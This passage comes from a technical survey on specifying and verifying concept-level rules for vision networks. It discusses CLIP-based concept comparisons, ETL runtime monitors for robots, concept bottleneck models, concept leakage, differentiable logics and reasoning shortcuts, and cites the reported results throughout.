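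Cheng and colleagues' design falls between the two. The driving network's early layers do most of the road recognition, and the verifier can ignore them, so a fairly simple detector on top may be enough. Their proof also covers images nobody has taken yet, but it depends on the monitor and works only for concepts the driving network has kept.

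## Can similarity to a caption or a reference picture define a concept?

Engineers who train a specification network need labelled images for every concept in their rules. A vision-language model may spare them the labelling. OpenAI trained CLIP, the best-known such model, on a huge collection of captioned images, so it relates pictures to most of the words people use. An engineer can use CLIP to turn the word "wheels" into a condition on another network's hidden layer without labelling any images. The engineer can also define a concept with a few reference pictures instead of a word. The predicate then holds whenever the camera's view is similar enough to one of them.

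### Pictures and captions in one space

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both until the list for a picture points in nearly the same direction as the list for its caption. The usual measure of this agreement is cosine similarity:

```
cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)
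```

Here a·b is the inner product and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is 1 if the two lists point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Length makes no difference, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in slightly different directions and have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96.

Similarity to a caption is enough to classify pictures. The engineer writes a caption for each class, such as "An image of a truck", and picks the class whose caption has the highest cosine similarity with the picture. On RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, CLIP classifies 98.79 percent of the test images correctly this way.

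### A language for comparing concepts

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, apply the same procedure to concepts instead of classes. Their specification language, Con_spec, has a short grammar:

```
E ::=  >(x, con1, con2)  |  predict(x, c)  |  ¬E  |  E ∧ E  |  E ∨ E
```

The predicate `predict(x, c)` is true when the classifier under test gives image x the label c. The strength predicate, `>(x, con1, con2)`, is true when con1 is more strongly present in x than con2. The rest is ordinary logic. Leaving out the x, the rule "if the prediction is truck, wheels is stronger than ears" becomes

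```
predict(truck)  ⇒  wheels > ears
```

The grammar doesn't fix what "strongly present" means. Engineers have to supply a function, called rep, that takes a concept and an image and returns a number. It could be a specification network of the kind Xie and colleagues use. Mangal and colleagues use CLIP. They put the concept's name into dozens of captions, such as "a photo containing a metallic object", run them through the text encoder and average the results. The average, q_con, gives the concept's direction, and its strength in image x is

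```
rep(con)(x) = cos(g(x), q_con)
```

where g is CLIP's image encoder.

Comparing the strengths of two concepts avoids the need for a threshold, but it doesn't show whether either concept is present. A photograph of the open sea contains neither wheels nor ears, yet one of the two scores will almost certainly be higher. A photograph of a dog leaning out of a truck contains both, but "wheels > ears" and "ears > wheels" can't both be true.

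The language also has a predicate for simple presence, `hasCon(x, con)`, which requires `con` to be stronger than every other concept in the vocabulary. Taken literally, this means no image can have two concepts, since metallic would have to be stronger than wheels and wheels stronger than metallic. In one of the paper's examples, an image with metallic and wheels but not ears should be labeled "truck" or "car". Under the literal definition, no image meets this condition, so the rule holds vacuously. In practice, Mangal and colleagues compare each concept only with concepts that are irrelevant to the image. This fixes the problem, but someone has to know roughly what the image shows to decide which concepts are irrelevant.

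### Reading another network through CLIP

To check such a rule on ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, a verifier would seem to need both ResNet18 and CLIP's much larger image encoder. Mangal and colleagues avoid this with a method from Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, who found that an affine map (weighted sums plus a constant) can translate one network's representation of an image into another's surprisingly well. If f(x) is the list of activations in ResNet18's last hidden layer, the map is M f(x) + d, with M and d chosen to minimise the average over the training images of

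```
‖ M f(x) + d − g(x) ‖²
```

Moayeri and colleagues chose an affine map because a more flexible one might change the content of a representation instead of translating it. They then compared the translated representations directly with captions. American lobster was one of the top classes for "red food", and uncooked lobsters scored lowest within that class, although the network under study had never trained on text. On RIVAL10's attributes, the scores reached an AUROC of 0.8, which means that an image with the attribute outscores an image without it about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Researchers still use the same map, for instance in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026).

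With the map, the strength of a concept in ResNet18 is cos(M f(x) + d, q_con), so the query no longer needs CLIP's image encoder. It doesn't need most of ResNet18 either, because the solver can search over lists of activations, as in Cheng and colleagues' work on the Audi network. Mangal and colleagues prove that the rule holds for a set of images exactly when it holds for the set of activations those images produce.

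### Working the truck rule through the equations

In ResNet18 a single set of weighted sums, A w + b, turns the 512 activations w into scores for the ten classes. A counterexample to the truck rule is a list w for which

```
l_i ≤ w_i ≤ u_i                       for each of the 512 activations
(A w + b)_truck ≥ (A w + b)_c         for each of the other nine classes c
z = M w + d
cos(z, ears) > cos(z, wheels)
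```

The first line keeps w inside a chosen box. The second makes the label "truck", and the third translates w into CLIP's space. The last line looks nonlinear, because cosine similarity divides by the length of z, which involves a square root. But both sides divide by the same length, so it cancels. If the directions for wheels and ears have length 1, the line becomes

```
z·ears > z·wheels
```

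Every constraint is now linear, and the solver SCIP took at most a few seconds per rule. The length of z cancels only because the rule compares two concepts in the same image. It would stay in the formula for a rule such as "the strength of wheels is at least 0.25". A network with several layers after the chosen representation would also need extra constraints for its ReLUs.

A toy version has two activations, w1 and w2, each between 0 and 1. The score for "truck" is w1, the score for "cat" is w2, and the map gives z = (w1, w2 + 0.2). The direction for wheels is (1, 0) and the direction for ears is (0, 1). The rule fails if the label is "truck" but z has a higher cosine with ears than with wheels, which requires w1 ≥ w2 and w2 + 0.2 > w1. Both hold at w = (0.5, 0.4), where z = (0.5, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.64 with wheels and 0.77 with ears. If the activations are restricted to w1 ≥ 0.6 and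 w2 ≤ 0.3, then z1 ≥ 0.6 and z2 ≤ 0.5, so the rule holds.

Mangal and colleagues also measure how badly a rule fails. They replace the last line with z·ears > ε + z·wheels and look for the largest possible ε, which is 0.2 in the toy version with the full range of activations. This number grows with the length of z, so unlike a difference between two cosines, it can be larger than 2.

Substituting M w + d for z shows that the predicate "wheels > ears" is true when a weighted sum of the activations w exceeds a constant. The predicate is therefore a linear readout whose weights come from captions instead of labelled photographs.

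### Which rules held for ResNet18

RIVAL10 suits this test because annotators marked 18 attributes on its photographs, such as wheels, ears, hairy and metallic. Mangal and colleagues called an attribute relevant to a class if more than 70 percent of the class's training images had it. Trucks have six relevant attributes (wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text) and 12 irrelevant ones, which gives 6 × 12 = 72 comparisons that should hold for a truck. Frogs have only one relevant attribute, wet, which gives 17 comparisons. The ten classes have 522 comparisons in total.

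The ResNet18 model labels 96.73 percent of the test images correctly. The affine map accounts for about 79 percent of the variation in CLIP's representations of the test images (R² = 0.786). Most of the truck comparisons held for a large majority of truck photographs, both in CLIP and in ResNet18 through the map. The exceptions mostly involved "text". For the proofs, Mangal and colleagues kept only the comparisons that held on more than 95 percent of the training images.

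They chose the box in three ways. The widest box runs from the smallest to the largest value of each activation over all photographs that ResNet18 labels "truck". A narrower one uses only the photographs that ResNet18 correctly labels "truck". They also grouped the photographs by activation pattern and drew a box around each group, which gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

The proofs mostly failed. For trucks in the two wide boxes, "rectangular > patterned" had the smallest violation and "wheels > colored-eyes" had a large one. Results were better in the separate boxes, though different rules held in different boxes. Every rule had zero violation in only three boxes, two for trucks and one for cars. Each of these contained a single list of activations, so the proof adds nothing to running the network on that one photograph. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only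 in small regions, much as local robustness does.

They expected fewer violations around correctly classified images, because the model should be using the right concepts there, and they found fewer. But the box for correct images lies inside the box for all images with the same label, so its worst case can't be worse than the larger box's. The result therefore doesn't show that correct predictions rest on better concepts.

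It is also hard to say that ResNet18 caused the failures. Mangal and colleagues attribute many of them to noise in the box, and they didn't use Cheng and colleagues' limits on the differences between neighbouring neurons to exclude any of that noise.

The same team tested CLIP on its own, without ResNet18 or the map. They centred each box on the average representation of a class and extended it by 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations in every dimension. The solver found counterexamples to all 37 truck rules and all 32 car rules, even in the smallest boxes. The violation was about 0.3 in the smallest boxes and about 6 in the largest. To check that the boxes contain realistic images, they generated pictures from the centre of the car box. These had recognisable parts of cars, but they are weak evidence about the rest of the box. If the 512 numbers varied independently and followed normal distributions,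 fewer than one real photograph in ten billion would fall inside even the largest box. The numbers are surely correlated, so the true share is higher, but we don't know by how much.

Mangal and colleagues describe rules like the truck rule as checks that the model predicts "truck" for the right reasons. A proof of the rule would not show this either, because "wheels" can be strong in the representation without affecting the label. To test for an effect, some of the same researchers later erased concepts from the representation and looked for the smallest sets whose removal changes the label (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*). CLIP's representations of images and of text also lie in separate cones, and an offset like this can favour one concept in every image, just as the constant 0.2 favours ears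 in the toy version. The 2026 paper corrects for this by subtracting the average from both kinds of representation before comparing them.

### Photographs on which the two spaces disagree

A perfect map would always translate ResNet18's representation of a photograph into CLIP's own. Mangal and colleagues show two photographs for which the map clearly doesn't do this. In one, ResNet18 labels a plane as a ship. Given the photograph itself, CLIP correctly labels it a plane, but classifying the translated representation with CLIP's captions gives "ship".

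The disagreement could mean that the map lost information, or that ResNet18 had represented the plane as something like a ship and the map translated this correctly. In the second case the disagreement is useful, because the strengths describe what ResNet18 has encoded, not what is in the picture.

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) build a debugging method on this second reading. They split ResNet18 into an encoder, which computes the representation, and a head, which turns it into a label. When ResNet18 mislabels an image that CLIP gets right, they classify the translated representation with CLIP's captions. A wrong result suggests that the error is in the encoder, and a correct result suggests that it is in the head. ResNet18 mislabels 163 test images, of which CLIP labels 145 correctly. The method attributes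 61 of those 145 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head.

To find out whether these verdicts can be trusted, they damaged the network on purpose by randomising a few of its weights:

| Damaged part | Errors blamed on the encoder | Errors blamed on the head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 84 |
| All convolutional layers of the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| One block of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

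The method works well for the two large changes. When only a single block of the encoder is damaged, the method attributes most of the errors to the wrong part, which Hu and colleagues call surprising. This may be because the damaged representation is still closest to the right caption, even though it has moved enough to cause errors in the head.

The comparisons can also serve as a runtime monitor. The 18 concepts form 18 × 18 = 324 ordered pairs, each giving one comparison. Hu and colleagues check an image's pattern of true and false comparisons against the typical patterns for right and wrong answers. In tests with three common attacks that make tiny changes to the pixels, the monitor flagged 68 to 74 percent of the altered images and passed 79 to 95 percent of the clean ones.

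The monitor did worse on ordinary mistakes. The introduction gives a detection accuracy of about 80 percent for both kinds of error, but in the detailed results the monitor caught 16.3 percent of misclassified images overall. That figure can't be a simple pooling of the rates for single classes, which range from 50 to 100 percent. Only about 40 misclassified images were left for this test, or roughly four per class.

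Another problem with rules for cars is that the definition of every concept depends on how CLIP reacts to road conditions. Hu and colleagues found that their version of CLIP was only 14.8 percent accurate when the brightness changed. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that CLIP is also vulnerable to deliberately altered images.

### Does the score for "wheels" detect wheels?

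A truck photograph usually gets a higher score for wheels than for ears. This would happen whether the score detected wheels or merely vehicles. The check on test images can't distinguish the two because it is done on whole classes. Telling them apart would require photographs of trucks with their wheels hidden.

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran a test of this kind. They picked a class and one of its typical parts, such as a bird species and its beak, and compared CLIP's average score for the part over three groups of images:

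| Dataset | Same class, part visible | Same class, part not visible | Another class, part absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (buildings) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is the share of trials in which the images without the part scored higher than the images with it, so 50 percent is chance level. CLIP's scores reliably fall when the class changes but barely fall when the part is missing. This is strong evidence that a CLIP score measures association with a class more than the presence of a part.

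If the same is true of wheels, then "if the prediction is truck, wheels is stronger than ears" means little more than "images the network classifies as trucks look more like vehicles than animals". That is still worth checking, but a network could satisfy it on every image without representing wheels. The AUROC of 0.8 doesn't show that the score detects wheels, because a score that only separated vehicles from animals would probably do well on "wheels" too.

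Kazmierczak and colleagues propose a correction that separates the evidence in the part itself from the evidence in its surroundings. It uses the contributions of individual image patches inside CLIP. The affine map can't supply these contributions because its input is 512 numbers that summarise the whole image. Verifying a corrected definition would therefore probably require putting CLIP's image encoder back into the query.

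### Reference pictures and rules over time

Some conditions are easier to show than to describe. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, let an engineer define "the gripper is not holding the object" with pictures of an empty gripper. An encoder turns each picture into a target embedding. A predicate in their language, Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), consists of the set of targets, a distance function d, a threshold ε, a direction of comparison, and a rule for combining several distances into one. In the usual case it holds for the current embedding z when

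```
min { d(z, z_g) : z_g is a target }  ≤  ε
```

or in words, when z is within ε of the nearest target.

Most rules for robots concern the order of events, so ETL adds the operator U, "until". The formula φ1 U φ2 holds at step i if φ2 holds at some step j ≥ i and φ1 holds at every step from i up to but not including j. For example, "the gripper holds the object until the object is over the box" has this form. "Eventually φ", written F φ, is True U φ, and "always φ", written G φ, is ¬F ¬φ. "Reach A and later B" is F(A ∧ F B).

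ETL is a language for runtime monitors, which check the formula only on the robot's current run. Such a monitor proves nothing about other runs, but it doesn't have to search for strange inputs, and the encoder can be as large as the hardware allows.

One of the paper's examples checks "always not holding the object" over four video frames, with a threshold of 0.409:

| Frame | Distance to the nearest target | Threshold minus distance |
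|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.327 | 0.082 |
| 13 | 0.374 | 0.035 |
| 14 | 0.403 | 0.006 |
| 15 | 0.427 | −0.018 |

The last column gives the margin by which the predicate holds in each frame. An "always" rule must hold in every frame, so its margin is the smallest of the four, −0.018 (the paper reports −0.019). The rule fails at frame 15, when the gripper closes on the object.

### How to choose the threshold

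The same run would have passed with a threshold of 0.44. Kapoor and colleagues therefore set the threshold ε using recorded runs where the truth is known for every frame. One method tries every distance in the recordings as a threshold and keeps the one with the best F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses.

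The other method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that makes no assumption about how the distances are distributed. For each recorded run, take the frames in which the concept is truly present and note the largest distance among them. Any smaller threshold would miss at least one of these frames. Sort these values over the n runs, choose an acceptable failure rate α, and set ε to the k-th smallest value, where

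```
k = ⌈ (1 − α)(n + 1) ⌉
```

With 40 runs and α = 0.1, k is 0.9 × 41 = 36.9 rounded up to 37, so ε is the 37th smallest of the 40 values. For a new run of the same kind, the predicate then has at least a 90 percent probability of detecting the concept in every frame where it is present.

This is a real guarantee about a learned concept, but it covers only misses. A threshold so large that every frame counts as a detection would satisfy it too. Extra detections are harmless when the concept is something to avoid, such as an obstacle, but dangerous when it is a goal, because the monitor may report that the robot has put down a load it is still carrying. The guarantee also holds only if the new run resembles the recorded ones, and someone has to label those recordings, so reference pictures don't entirely remove the need for labels.

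### How well the monitors matched the truth

Kapoor and colleagues compared ETL with the true state of affairs in a simulated car, simulated robot arms and recordings of real ones. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the monitor detects:

| Setting | Concept | Precision | Recall | Frames judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | At the goal | 0.87 | 0.83 | 98.6% |
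| Simulated car | Near the obstacle | 0.69 | 0.94 | 96.5% |
| Real robot arm | Holding an object | 0.72 | 0.75 | 70.1% |
| Real robot arm | Has released the object | 0.16 | 1.00 | 16.3% |

The car's figures use the threshold with the best F1 score. Switching to the conformal threshold raised recall for the goal from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision to 0.79. Recall for the obstacle, where a miss matters most, fell from 0.94 to 0.92. The car's monitor got the order of two goals right in every test run.

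On three simulated tasks with robot arms, ETL had an average F1 score of 0.817, compared with 0.790 and 0.751 for two other monitors that use embeddings. With the conformal threshold, its average fell to 0.789, almost the same as the better of the other two. Its score for sorting coloured blocks into matching boxes was 0.593, and the other two did no better. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that unusual situations in this task produce ambiguous changes in the embedding.

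ETL had a mean F1 score of 0.813 on five recordings of real arms doing jobs with several phases, and it got the order of phases right in four of them. It failed on one whose phases looked too much alike, and its F1 score on a job with four phases was only 0.531. Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model that judged the frames from a written description of each phase, had a mean F1 score of 0.390. But this was the two-billion-parameter version from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

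The worst result in the table, for "has released the object", comes from a separate set of 15 recordings. An open gripper looks the same before it picks something up as after it lets go, so the monitor reported a release in almost every frame. Otherwise it could not have had a recall of 1.00 while judging only 16.3 percent of frames correctly. Kapoor and colleagues report that the monitor got the order of holding and releasing right in every recording. This is weak evidence that it can detect a release, because they had selected recordings that contain a grasp followed by a release, and a monitor that reports a release in almost every frame will report one after any grasp.

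The definition is partly at fault, because whether a gripper *has released* something depends on the past, which a single frame doesn't show. An engineer could define "open gripper" with reference pictures and express the history with temporal operators, as in F(holding ∧ F open).

### Circles and octagons

A car has to tell an octagonal stop sign from a round red no-entry sign, but the two shapes differ only slightly within a single frame. A measure of overall similarity would probably confuse them. How serious this is depends on how far apart the encoder places the two shapes compared with the errors in the representation.

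Suppose the direction for "octagon" is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for "circle" is (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine similarity is 0.96, and a picture of an octagon has the representation (0.6, 0.8). The comparison "octagon > circle" changes its answer where the picture's similarities to the two directions are equal, which is only 0.14 away. For two concepts at right angles, the distance is 0.71. An error of 0.2 in the wrong direction would therefore make the octagon count as a circle, but wouldn't make wheels count as ears. Errors of this size are plausible, since the map from ResNet18 to CLIP left about a fifth of the variation unexplained.

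Reference pictures have a similar difficulty. Here the two shapes are 0.28 apart, so the threshold has to be smaller than that to exclude a circle. But two photographs of stop signs, one taken at noon and one in the rain, may be further apart than 0.28, and then no threshold around one picture will include both and still exclude the circle. More reference pictures would help, but a round sign would then be more likely to come close to one of them.

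None of these studies compared circles with octagons. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from the gripper before and after a release, the robot phases that looked alike, and the bird parts that barely changed CLIP's score. The gripper is the weakest parallel, since no encoder could tell the two cases apart from one frame. The bird result is more worrying because the difference was visible in the photographs, yet CLIP's scores barely reflected it.

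A different encoder might do better. For the real robot arms, Kapoor and colleagues used an encoder from a model trained on the same collection of recordings, and report that it separated the phases better than a general-purpose one. Carmakers could likewise train an encoder to keep octagonal and round signs far apart, but they would need photographs labelled by sign shape, the same photographs they would need to train an ordinary stop-sign detector.

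## Can a network be built so that one layer consists of concepts?

Engineers who have photographs labelled by sign shape don't have to finish the driving network first and then search its layers for the concept. They can use the labels during training and make one layer out of the concepts they want. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea and gave it its current name. A concept bottleneck model has two stages:

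```
c = g(x)     from the image to the named concepts
y = f(c)     from the concepts to the answer
```

The second stage receives only c. In one application, x is a knee x-ray, c lists ten findings such as bone spurs, and y is the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken something else for a bone spur can correct that entry, and the model recomputes the severity.

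Koh and colleagues resize one layer of an ordinary network to have one neuron per concept, then train each neuron to match people's labels for its concept. These neurons have names before training starts and keep their names and positions when engineers retrain the network, unlike the neurons of an ordinary hidden layer.

### Checking the second stage in eight cases

Suppose a car's concept layer has three yes-or-no entries, for a stop sign, a pedestrian and a green light. The second stage brakes if this score is at least 1:

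```
score = 3*sign + 2*pedestrian - 2*green
```

The rule is that the car brakes whenever the pedestrian entry is yes. Three entries have only eight combinations, so we can try them all:

| Sign | Pedestrian | Green | Score | Brakes? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | Doesn't apply |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | No | Doesn't apply |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes | Holds |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No | **Fails** |
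| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Yes | Doesn't apply |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Doesn't apply |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | Yes | Holds |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Yes | Holds |

The car would drive at a pedestrian who crosses while the car's light is green. Increasing the pedestrian weight from 2 to 3 raises that score to 1, and the rule then holds in every case.

This proof covers every possible array of pixels, because the image can affect the brakes only through the three entries. The first stage can be any size, because the verifier never has to analyse it. By contrast, Xie and colleagues' specification networks had to be tiny because the verifier searched through them starting from the pixels.

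A list of 112 concepts has about 5 × 10^33 combinations, too many to try. But if the second stage is a weighted sum, the engineer can set every concept that the rule leaves open to the value that lowers the score most, and check that one case. A second stage with several layers needs an ordinary verifier, but that stage is still much smaller than an image network.

What we have proved is that the car brakes if the pedestrian *entry* is yes. To get the rule that people want, we also need

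```
for every x:  if x shows a pedestrian,  then g(x)_pedestrian = yes
```

and the condition on x is as hard to write in pixels as it was before. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroStrata*, propose a design for autonomous vehicles that accepts this division. They would formally verify the high-level programs, and test and monitor the learned components below them. This is sensible, but the step from pixels to pedestrians is in the part that they only test and monitor.

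### What the bottleneck does to accuracy

The original results were encouraging. Koh and colleagues used the same 11,788 bird photographs as Elboher and colleagues, with 112 attributes such as wing colour as concepts. An ordinary network misidentified 17.5 percent of the test birds, compared with 24.0 percent for a bottleneck model whose two stages were trained separately and 19.9 percent for one whose stages were trained together. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary network. They also predicted the concepts much more accurately, getting about 3 percent of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9.3 percent for linear readouts fitted to the ordinary network.

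Later results depend heavily on what the second stage receives. A hard model passes on only yes or no for each concept, while a soft model passes on a graded score, such as 0.83. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, compared three models of each kind with an unrestricted network:

| Dataset | Concepts per class | Hard models | Soft models | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
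| Birds (CUB) | 0.56 | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 0.25 | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 4 | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

PartImageNet has 40 concepts for 158 classes, and many classes share the same parts. Even a classifier given the true yes-or-no values reached only about 12 percent accuracy, so the hard models did nearly as well as the concept list allows. The soft models reached over 70 percent with the same 40 concepts, so most of their accuracy must come from something in the scores other than whether each part is present.

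### How a score can say more than its name

Researchers call this concept leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues study it in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) using the rule y = c1 OR c2. Suppose a soft model gives c1 a score of 0.9 when c1 is true. When c1 is false, the score is 0.1 if c2 is also false, but 0.4 if c2 is true. Both 0.1 and 0.4 count as "no", so the model classifies c1 perfectly. But y can be determined from the c1 score alone, since y is false only when that score is 0.1.

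Their measure of leakage compares how much the score and the true concept each tell us about y:

```
leakage of c1  =  I(score; y)/H(y)  −  I(c1; y)/H(y)     (or 0 if this is negative)
```

H(y) is the uncertainty about y, and I is how much knowing the other quantity reduces it. If all four combinations of c1 and c2 are equally common, knowing the true c1 removes 38 percent of the uncertainty about y. Knowing the score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62.

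Ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, and both got every concept and every answer right. They then replaced the predicted scores with the true concept values. One model's accuracy didn't suffer. The other, trained with less weight on the concept labels, had depended on the extra information in its predicted scores, and its accuracy was now 67 percentage points below that of a second stage trained on the true values.

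Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images of CIFAR-100, so that a picture of a bus might get the labels of a tulip, and retraining each model. A model that relies on its concepts should then do no better than chance (1 percent). The hard model scored 1.0 percent, but a label-free model, which learns its concept scores from CLIP instead of people's labels, still scored 65.3 percent, about as well as with the unshuffled scores.

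The label-free result has a simple mathematical explanation. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that such models compute concepts as W1·h, a set of weighted sums of an image representation h, and then compute the answer as W2·(W1·h). Two sets of weighted sums in a row equal a single set W·h, so with enough concepts the model can work as an ordinary classifier whatever the concepts are called. With random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as the concepts, these models were still more than 85 percent accurate on 100 classes of photographs. Adding a ReLU layer before the concepts made the names matter, and irrelevant concepts then lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

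A low leakage score isn't always good. One architecture in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scores near zero because it predicts the answer from the image without using its concepts.

A proof is still valid when there is leakage, but leakage changes what we can conclude from it. Checking the eight cases is no longer enough when scores are graded. If a pedestrian score of 0.5 counts as yes and the light is green, the corrected controller computes 3 × 0.5 − 2 = −0.5 and doesn't brake. A verifier can check the whole range of scores and would find this failure. But even when the verifier proves a rule, the second stage may be responding to a bend in the road that the first stage has encoded in the second decimal place of the "pedestrian" score.

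Hard models avoid this if engineers train the two stages separately, and they needn't be less accurate than soft ones. Park's model uses binary concepts but accounts for which ones tend to occur together. It identified 72.4 percent of the birds correctly, compared with 67.5 percent for a standard soft model.

### Turning a rule into a penalty

Engineers can also put the rule itself into training. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) gives the usual form:

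```
total loss = ordinary loss + λ * penalty for breaking the rule
```

Training lowers the loss in small steps, so the penalty for breaking a rule has to shrink gradually as the network gets closer to obeying it. The values "true" and "false" don't provide a gradual penalty. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) defines a differentiable logic as a syntax for rules and a translation from that syntax into loss functions.

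Take the rule "if there is a pedestrian, brake", with a pedestrian score p = 0.9 and a braking score b = 0.6. Three well-known methods translate it as follows:

| Method | Reading of the rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DL2 | p ≤ b | max(p − b, 0) = 0.3 |
| Semantic loss | True with probability 1 − p(1 − b) = 0.64 | −ln 0.64 = 0.45 |
| Logic tensor networks | True to degree min(1, 1 − p + b) = 0.7 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |

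Semantic loss treats the two scores as independent probabilities. Logic tensor networks use fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. The formula here is one of several definitions of "if" in fuzzy logic. When a rule joins two parts with "and", DL2 adds their penalties, according to *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022).

A low penalty doesn't prove that the network obeys the rule, because training averages the penalty over examples. If the network breaks the rule by 0.3 on one image in 10,000 and obeys it on the rest, the average DL2 penalty is 0.00003. Even a penalty of zero covers only the images it was computed on. DL2 can also search around each training image for the worst violation, but a failed search doesn't show that none exists. These methods are best seen as preparation for a verifier, which checks the network once its weights are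 fixed.

All three penalties also fall when b rises or when p falls. The network can therefore satisfy the rule by braking harder or by lowering its confidence that a pedestrian is present. Labels for "pedestrian" discourage the second solution. Without them, training can change what the concept means.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Suppose engineers fix the second stage as y = c1 XOR c2, which is true when exactly one of the two concepts is true. They train the first stage using only labels for y. The network may then learn this:

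| True c1 | True c2 | Network's c1 | Network's c2 | y, from either pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network has swapped "true" and "false" for both concepts, but every answer is still right and the penalty for breaking the rule is zero. A verifier that checks the second stage in all four cases will also report success. This is a reasoning shortcut, which *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes as an unintended optimum of the training objective. More training won't remove it, because the network already has the best possible score.

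Shortcuts don't require an odd rule like XOR. The detector that treats stop signs and red lights as the same thing has learned one, and in another example from *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a car's red-light entry also comes on for pedestrians. The car still stops whenever it should. But if engineers reuse the first stage in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may also ignore pedestrians. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) lists formal verification, including the work of Xie and colleagues, among the uses that depend on avoiding shortcuts.

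Whether a shortcut is possible depends on the rules, the training data, the objective and the network's architecture. In the XOR example, if one network sees the whole input and sets both concepts, it can map each of the four true combinations to either of the two combinations with the same y. That gives 2^4 = 16 ways to get every answer right, only one of which is intended. If separate networks compute c1 and c2, each from its own part of the input, only two ways remain, the intended one and the one that flips the values of both concepts. A single reliable label for c1 would then be enough to tell them apart.

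A second rule that requires the network to predict c1 AND c2 as well prevents the double swap, which would turn two false concepts into two true ones. This leaves only the intended meaning if each concept has its own network, but a single network for both can still exchange c1 and c2, since neither rule depends on their order. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that ruling out such exchanges is necessary to exclude shortcuts but not sufficient in general.

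These counts apply when the training data contain all four combinations and the network makes no errors. Other remedies are less dependable. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) reports that a network trained to add handwritten digits still learned the wrong digits when it also had to reconstruct its input.

Recent measurements show a similar gap between answers and concepts in bottleneck models. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) tested a label-free model that had to spot a red pill among computer-drawn objects. Its F1 was 0.96 for the answer but only 0.57 for the concepts. The model's scores are graded and leakage could explain much of the gap, so this isn't a clean measurement of shortcuts.

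### Who labels the concepts?

Labels for every concept are the most direct protection against shortcuts, but producing them is a lot of work. Labelling 112 attributes on 11,788 photographs takes about 1.3 million yes-or-no judgments.

Vision-language models can label concepts cheaply, but the quality of their labels varies widely. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with human ones. On the birds, Grounding DINO had a precision of 97 percent and a recall of 90 percent. On celebrity faces, the best model had a precision of 69 percent and a recall of 67 percent. On the computer-drawn objects, CLIP's figures were 32 and 30 percent, perhaps because these pictures differ from its training data. The models were small even for 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

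The 2026 study added expert labels to 340 of the 48,000 training pictures of drawn objects and used CLIP's representation to spread them to similar pictures. The F1 score for the concepts rose to 0.91. The cost of labeling is therefore a weaker objection than it was in 2020, at least for concepts that the underlying representation already separates well.

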